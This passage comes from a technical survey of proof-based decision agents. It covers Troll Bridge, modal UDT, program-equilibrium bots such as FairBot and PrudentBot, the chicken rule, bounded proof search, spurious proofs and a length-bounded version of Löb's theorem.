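If the troll also checks PA+1, crossing yields −10 when PA+1 is inconsistent. This condition, written □□⊥, holds at worlds 0 and 1, and the agent crosses at both and gets −10. It ignores the failure at world 0 but not the one at world 1, so at world 2 it can't prove that crossing yields 10. "Staying yields 10" still counts as proved at world 2 because the agent didn't stay at world 1. The agent therefore stays and gets 0. From world 3 on, the best sentence it can prove is "staying yields 0".

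| World | Troll checks PA | Troll checks PA+1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | cross, −10 | cross, −10 |
| 1 | cross, 10 | cross, −10 |
| 2 and above | cross, 10 | stay, 0 |

In general, an agent that tests crossing first crosses only if its system is at least one step above the troll's in the tower. If it tests staying first, it crosses if its system is at least as high as the troll's. So in this problem, the agent needs exactly one more consistency axiom to cross if it tests crossing first.

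Each of these trolls poses a single fair problem, and for each there is an agent that crosses. The story sounds worse because its troll checks the agent's own logic, so each agent gets a new problem, as in drnickbone's argument. When an agent moves up the tower to a stronger proof system, the troll moves up too. The optimality theorem does not cover how well an agent does on the problem written to match it.

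One commenter under *Troll Bridge* imagined the agent defending its decision to stay by arguing that critics who want a different choice don't really believe their logic might be inconsistent, and that they should supply a new theory of logic. For the original troll, the new theory only needs Con(PA). Demski says in the same discussion that he is not reasoning in PA himself and is provisionally assuming that PA is consistent. Under that assumption crossing is obviously safe, and an agent that shares it does cross. This makes the agent's choice look more like a lack of information than a mistake. Demski's complaint about the reasoning still applies, though, because an agent faced with a troll that checks the agent's own proof system still proves that the bridge would explode.

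### When the universe looks for proofs about the agent

Outside the class of extensional problems, stronger axioms may not help at all. LaVictoire, working with Herreshoff, found two very simple universes that no agent describable in provability logic can handle equally well. The agent has two actions, left and right, and each universe has a good and a bad outcome:

- In the first universe, the outcome is good if PA proves that the agent goes left.
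- In the second universe, the outcome is good if PA proves that the agent goes right.

Each universe is easy on its own, since a program that always goes left succeeds in the first and one that always goes right succeeds in the second. But an agent that must choose based on a description of its universe can't succeed in both. At world 0, every formula of the form □φ is true, so the agent's choice there can't depend on which universe it is in. Yet to succeed, it must go left at every world, including world 0, in the first universe and right at every world in the second.

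Modal UDT with left tested first succeeds in the first universe. In the second, it goes left at worlds 0 and 1 and right from world 2 on. It therefore goes right in reality, which is the action the universe rewards, but PA can't prove that it does, so the outcome is bad. Adding an axiom φ doesn't change this, because □(φ→X) also holds automatically at world 0. The axiom affects what the agent can prove, but the universe still searches for proofs in PA.

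The prisoner's dilemma between programs that read each other's source code belongs to the same class, because each program's move can depend on what is provable about the other. Barasz and colleagues study FairBot, a program that cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, although it could safely defect. Their PrudentBot avoids this by also requiring a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

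PrudentBot has to search for this second proof in a stronger system, PA+1. At world 0 everything has a proof, so PrudentBot cooperates with DefectBot there, and PA can't prove that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot. PA+1 excludes world 0, so it can prove this. If PrudentBot used PA for both proofs, it would fail its own test and defect against an exact copy of itself. Using a much stronger system than PA+1 for the second proof does no harm and lets PrudentBot cooperate with more opponents.

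The same paper describes WaitFairBot, which has a parameter K and defects at worlds 0 to K. At each later world n, it cooperates if its opponent cooperated at every world from K to n − 1. Barasz and colleagues state that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot will fail to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot if K is large enough.

Calculating the moves world by world confirms this. An agent's move at world K depends only on lower worlds, where WaitFairBot has behaved like DefectBot. If K is large enough, the agent has settled on defecting against DefectBot by then, so it also defects against WaitFairBot at world K. WaitFairBot therefore defects at world K+1 and at every later world.

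For any particular K, a version of FairBot can reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot by searching in a stronger system, PA+(K+1). This version ignores worlds 0 to K, where WaitFairBot defects, and cooperates at every world up to K+1. WaitFairBot therefore starts cooperating at world K+1, and both keep cooperating from there. If FairBot searched in PA+K instead, it would take the defection at world K into account and defect at world K+1, and the two programs would end up defecting against each other.

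## Searching with limited time or without a highest outcome

Modal UDT searches a list of outcomes from the best down, but some problems have no best outcome. It also needs an oracle that answers every question about provability, because it moves down the list only after learning that no action provably leads to the current outcome. A computer can replace the oracle only when provability logic describes the whole problem. An agent that collects lower bounds needs neither a best outcome nor an oracle, but its choice may then depend on how long the proofs are.

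### No place to start

If utility can be any whole number, a descending search can't begin, because there is no highest utility. The same is true if the possible utilities are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, even though they are all below 1. If there is a highest utility but no lowest, as with 10, 9, 8 and so on, the search can begin, but it never reaches the default action if none of the sentences it checks is provable.

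An agent with an oracle could search upwards instead. If PA proves that an action yields at least n, it also proves this for every smaller number. So for each action, the agent can ask whether PA proves that it yields at least 0, then at least 1, and so on until the first "no". If the answer for 0 is already "no", the agent goes down until the first "yes". It then takes the action with the highest provable bound. But if PA proves that the agent does not take some action a, PA also proves that a yields at least n for every n. The search for a then never ends, and a has no highest bound to compare with the others.

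The agent therefore needs a separate rule for refuted actions, and ignoring them would be a mistake. An agent that ignores every action PA refutes, and takes a default if PA refutes them all, will always take the default. For any other action, a proof that the agent does not take it would keep the agent from taking it, so by Löb's theorem PA refutes that action.

The chicken rule is to take an action as soon as it is refuted. Benson-Tilsen uses a first guess of ∞, which has much the same effect. If the climbing agent follows the chicken rule and checks S first, it takes S at world 0 of the running example, C at world 1, and S from world 2 on, the same choices as the lower-bound search that starts at 10. The climb always ends in this example because PA can prove that S yields at most 10 and C at most −100, so proving a higher bound for either action would refute that action.

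### A deadline instead of an oracle

A computer that lists the proofs of PA one after another will eventually reach any proof that exists, but if a sentence has no proof, the computer may search forever. Demski's suggestion, a bounded search, avoids this. The agent checks every proof of at most N symbols, keeps the highest lower bound it finds for each action, and takes the action whose bound is highest.

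The deadline also solves the problem of having no highest outcome. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* notes that, in its own proof system, a proof is at least as long as the sentence it proves. Proofs of at most N symbols can therefore contain only finitely many bounds, so there is a highest one among those the agent finds.

The soundness argument still works, so the agent gets at least the highest bound it has found. With the two banknotes, the agent gets at least 10 as long as the proof that the 10 yields at least 10 fits within the limit. A spurious proof that the 5 yields at least 20 can't fit within the limit, because the agent would act on it and make its conclusion false. PA does prove that the agent leaves the 5, by tracing the whole computation, but this proof is too long for the agent to find. A time limit that leaves room for the genuine proof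 therefore doesn't bring back the 5-and-10 problem for this kind of agent.

An agent with limited time may act on a poor bound, because it finds proofs in order of length and a short proof can be about a bad outcome. Suppose that in the running example the utility of S depends on a long calculation, and that a line elsewhere in the universe's code keeps all utilities at −150 or above. Suppose also, with invented lengths, that the shortest proof that either action yields at least −150 takes 200 symbols, the shortest proof that C yields at least −100 takes 300, and the shortest proof that S yields at least 8 takes 5,000. The agent lists S first and breaks ties in favour of S.

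| Limit in symbols | Best bound found for S | Best bound found for C | Choice | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | −150 | −150 | S | 10 |
| 1,000 | −150 | −100 | C | −100 |
| 10,000 | 8 | −100 | S | 10 |

More time never lowers the agent's guaranteed minimum utility, which rises here from −150 to −100 and then to 8, but it can lower the utility the agent actually gets. At 1,000 symbols, the agent knows just enough about C to prefer it. An agent that acted on the first proof it found would do no better than chance, because both actions have a 200-symbol proof and the choice would depend on which one the enumeration lists first.

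Searching every string up to even a short length limit is infeasible in practice. An alphabet of 20 symbols gives about 10¹³⁰ strings of 100 symbols, so a real program would need a more efficient way to find proofs, or someone to supply them.

### A proof from a malicious searcher

A malicious searcher can mislead an agent that acts on any valid proof it receives about which action is best. Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* shows how to build such a searcher. In its example, the universe U yields 5 if the agent A returns 1 and 10 otherwise, and A receives a proof P.

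Slepnev has a short program Q generate the proof P, so that P only has to mention Q. If P instead contained statements about A running on P, it would have to contain itself, which is impossible for a proof. Let X be the sentence "if A returns 1, U is 5, and if A returns anything else, U is at most 5", where A runs on the output of Q. Q goes through all possible proofs until it finds a proof of X, and returns it. X and Q mention each other, which quining allows.

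1. Suppose PA proves X. Then Q finds a proof of X and passes it to A.
2. A checks the proof, finds no mistake, and returns 1.
3. U pays 5, so the first half of X is true. The second half is true because A did not return anything else.
4. So if PA proves X, X is true. All this follows from the source code, so PA can prove it too.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X.

Q therefore finds a proof, and A returns 1 and gets 5 instead of 10. One commenter asked whether proving X means the proof system is unsound. It doesn't, because X is true.

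As another commenter explained, Q is dangerous because it ignores genuine proofs. An ordinary search would also accept a proof that action 2 is best and might find it first, so step 1 would no longer follow. Commenters tried to write a universe in which an ordinary search, checking proofs in order of length, is sure to find the spurious one first, but their constructions had gaps.

Slepnev warns that someone could build a bad searcher by accident. Suppose U runs a long, complicated calculation before it returns 10. The genuine proof that action 2 is best gets longer, but the spurious proof for action 1 stays about as long as before because it can ignore that part of the code. A searcher that starts with the actions likely to have short proofs may then give the agent the spurious one. If U returned 0 instead of 10 after the long calculation, the same proof would lead the agent to the right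 action for the wrong reason.

The harm comes from the second half of X, which puts an upper bound on what every action the agent does not take would yield. An agent that collects lower bounds could safely accept the same proof, because no valid proof, whoever selects it, can reduce the highest bound in its collection. It would add "action 1 yields at least 5" to the collection, continue its own search, and take action 2 once it found that action 2 yields at least 10.

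### An agent that sets its own limit

Slepnev, who gives Nesov part of the credit, also designed an agent that needs neither an oracle nor a limit fixed in advance. It proves exact utilities and works as follows:

1. Look for proofs of "if I take a, utility is u" until there is at least one for every action a. Let L be the length of the longest of these proofs.
2. Look for proofs of "I do not take a" that are shorter than 10^L. If there is one, take a.
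3. Otherwise, take the action with the highest utility found in step 1.

Step 2 is the chicken rule with a limit that depends on step 1. In the same universe, which pays 5 for action 1 and 10 for action 2, suppose the first proof about action 2 is the spurious "if I take action 2, utility is 0". L is at least the length of this proof, and is therefore probably larger than the source code of U, because the proof's conclusion mentions that code. The universe is so simple that the intended proof, "if I take action 2, utility is 10", is much shorter than 10^L. Combining the two proofs gives a fairly short proof that the agent does not take action 2. The agent finds a proof of this kind in step 2 and takes action 2, which makes the proof's conclusion false. This can't happen, because PA is sound. The agent therefore finds only the intended proofs in step 1, compares 5 with 10, and takes action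 2.

A commenter asked why the limit has to grow so fast, since L + 1 would also seem to stop every spurious proof that first refutes the action. That refutation would be no longer than L. Slepnev agreed that L + 1 should work in practice, and said the faster growth was mainly for reassurance and made it easier to prove things about the agent. Nesov pointed out that with L + 1, an action might have one proof of length L and another, for a different utility, of length L + 10, and that such a small difference is a poor reason to trust the shorter proof. With a limit of 10^L, any rival proof has to be much longer.

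Slepnev expected the method to fail when a spurious proof is exponentially shorter than the intended one. He thought malicious examples could probably be constructed but had not found any. Correctness also depends on how the universe program U is written, because replacing U with a logically equivalent program could lengthen the intended proof and break the argument. Slepnev accepted this because two programs are logically equivalent whenever they return the same value, and he didn't want all such programs to pose the same decision problem.

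The method doesn't help when the intended proof doesn't exist. In the running example, the agent can never take S. If it did, it would have found an exact utility for S in step 1, and by soundness this would be 10. But PA can trace any program that halts, so PA would prove that the agent takes S, that utility is therefore 10, and hence that PA is consistent. The agent therefore either takes C or searches forever. Testing C first fixed the exact search when the agent had an oracle, but the order makes no difference here because PA can trace the agent.

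In Troll Bridge, an agent that considers only the utilities 10, 0 and −10 and stays if there is a tie will not cross. To see why, we reason inside PA and assume that PA proves "if I cross, utility is −10" and that the agent crosses. It crosses either because it found a refutation of crossing or because its first proof about crossing showed a utility of 0 or 10. In both cases PA refutes crossing. But PA also proves that the agent crosses, by tracing its steps, so PA is inconsistent and the bridge explodes. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing yields −10. The agent therefore completes step 1, and it must then stay, because crossing would in fact yield 10 and make that proved sentence false. This argument works whichever action the agent tests first, whereas for modal UDT it failed if the agent tested staying first.

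This design works poorly with lower bounds, because in step 1 the agent keeps the first proof it finds for each action, and the first lower bound may be far too low. Step 2 can't correct this, because "S yields at least −150" is true and consistent with "S yields at least 8". The agent would have to keep collecting bounds, and then it would need a deadline again.

### A similar proposal from 2023

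In 2023, a LessWrong contributor proposed an agent based on a trick that the logician J. Barkley Rosser used to strengthen Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. Rosser's sentence states, roughly, that for every proof of it there is a shorter proof of its negation. The agent likewise compares proof lengths. It looks for a proof of each action's utility, but if it first finds a proof that it won't take an action, it immediately takes that action. The proposal requires that PA can prove some exact utility for every action.

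The contributor's main claim is that if the shortest proof of any sentence "if I take s, utility is r" has n steps, PA can't refute s within n steps. If it could, the agent would take s, and PA would be inconsistent. This argument needs only consistency, because the agent is an ordinary program and PA can prove what it does. The oracle agent of 2011 needed soundness. The designer can make refutations longer by having the agent search a little further, for example to n + 100 steps.

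Therefore, a proof that refutes an action and then derives an arbitrary utility from the refutation can't be the first proof about that action. The contributor did not claim that this covers all spurious proofs, since the idea of a spurious proof is somewhat vague. The proposal gives a small margin, like the version of Slepnev's agent with L + 1. Using 10^L also covers refutations that appear only when one combines a spurious proof with a much longer genuine one.

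Nesov replied that the idea was already known as the chicken rule, and the contributor added a note about this to the post. According to the discussion, the result also works without an oracle if one uses a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. The contributor welcomed this because giving the programs an oracle had felt a bit like cheating.

### Löb's theorem with a length limit

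One might hope that a deadline would prevent the proofs that mislead agents, since Löb's theorem in its usual form concerns proofs of any length. Critch shows that it doesn't if the deadline is long enough. Write □ₖX for "X has a proof of at most k symbols", and let p(k) be a statement about a program with limit k. Suppose PA proves, for all k at once,

□ₖp(k) → p(k).

Then p(k) is provable for every k above some number. Critch's theorem also allows limits f(k) other than k, as long as f(k) grows fast enough compared with the logarithm of k. The logarithm appears because a single general proof covers all values of k, and applying it to one value only requires writing that value down, which takes about log k symbols in binary. For large k, the proof is therefore far shorter than the limit.

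Critch's main example is FairBotₖ, a version of FairBot that considers only proofs of at most k symbols. Two copies of FairBotₖ cooperate with each other once k is large enough. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists about this case, and all of them either expected the copies to wait for each other until time ran out and then defect, or gave an invalid argument for cooperation. The result extends to pairs of different programs with different limits, provided each program cooperates when it finds a proof that the other will.

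The theorem also applies to a bad choice. Suppose an agent takes the 5 if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that taking the 5 yields 5 and taking the 10 yields 0, and otherwise takes the 10. If there is such a proof, the agent takes the 5 and makes the sentence true, so the theorem's condition holds and the agent takes the 5 for large k. If k is too small for the agent to complete any proof, it takes the 10. An agent that collects lower bounds up to the same limit takes the 10 whenever it has time to find the genuine proof, even if the limit is very large.

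Critch assumed that PA can confirm the existence of a k-symbol proof using not many more than k symbols, and thought a number proportional to k was realistic. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* replaces this assumption with a theorem for one concrete system that extends PA. The theorem gives a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, which is enough for Löb's theorem because the argument applies the bound only to proofs much shorter than k. Proving the bound takes about 96,000 of the roughly 159,000 lines of Lean code. The results that depend on Löb's theorem hold for all k above some threshold that nobody has calculated.

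The same work corrects a published example about DIMCID, a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". DIMCID defects against every opponent once its search limit is large enough, even a program that always cooperates. Critch and two co-authors had stated in 2022 that it cooperates with that program. DIMCID makes the same mistake as the agent that takes the 5, because a proof of the conditional would make it defect, which would make the premise false and the conditional true. By the bounded theorem, it therefore finds such a proof.

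These results concern cooperation, not a choice among utilities. The programs in the Lean work "make no reference to payoffs", and the authors use payoffs only to compare the results of different pairings. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, also presents the bounded theorem through the cooperation of two FairBots. None of the work found so far from 2025 or 2026 extends the theorem to agents that rank utilities.

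Such an extension would have to deal with failed searches. An agent that searches downwards reaches its second-best outcome only if it finds no proof for the best one, so predicting that choice requires a proof that the first search fails. This proof may be longer than the search limit. For example, a program might cooperate if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that it defects, and defect otherwise. Its search must fail, because if it succeeded, the program would cooperate and PA would have proved something false. The program therefore defects, but any proof in PA that the search fails and the program defects must be longer than k symbols, since otherwise the search would have found it.

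In provability logic, one can calculate by worlds or move to a stronger system such as PA+1 without counting symbols. When proof length is limited, one needs to know how many symbols it takes to prove that no contradiction has a proof of at most n symbols. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that such a proof needs at least n^ε symbols for some fixed ε greater than 0, but whether about n symbols are enough is an open question. The Lean work determines the result for 69 of the 78 pairs among its twelve main programs, and the other nine depend on this question. In a descending search with a limit, the same question would arise again at every level below the first.
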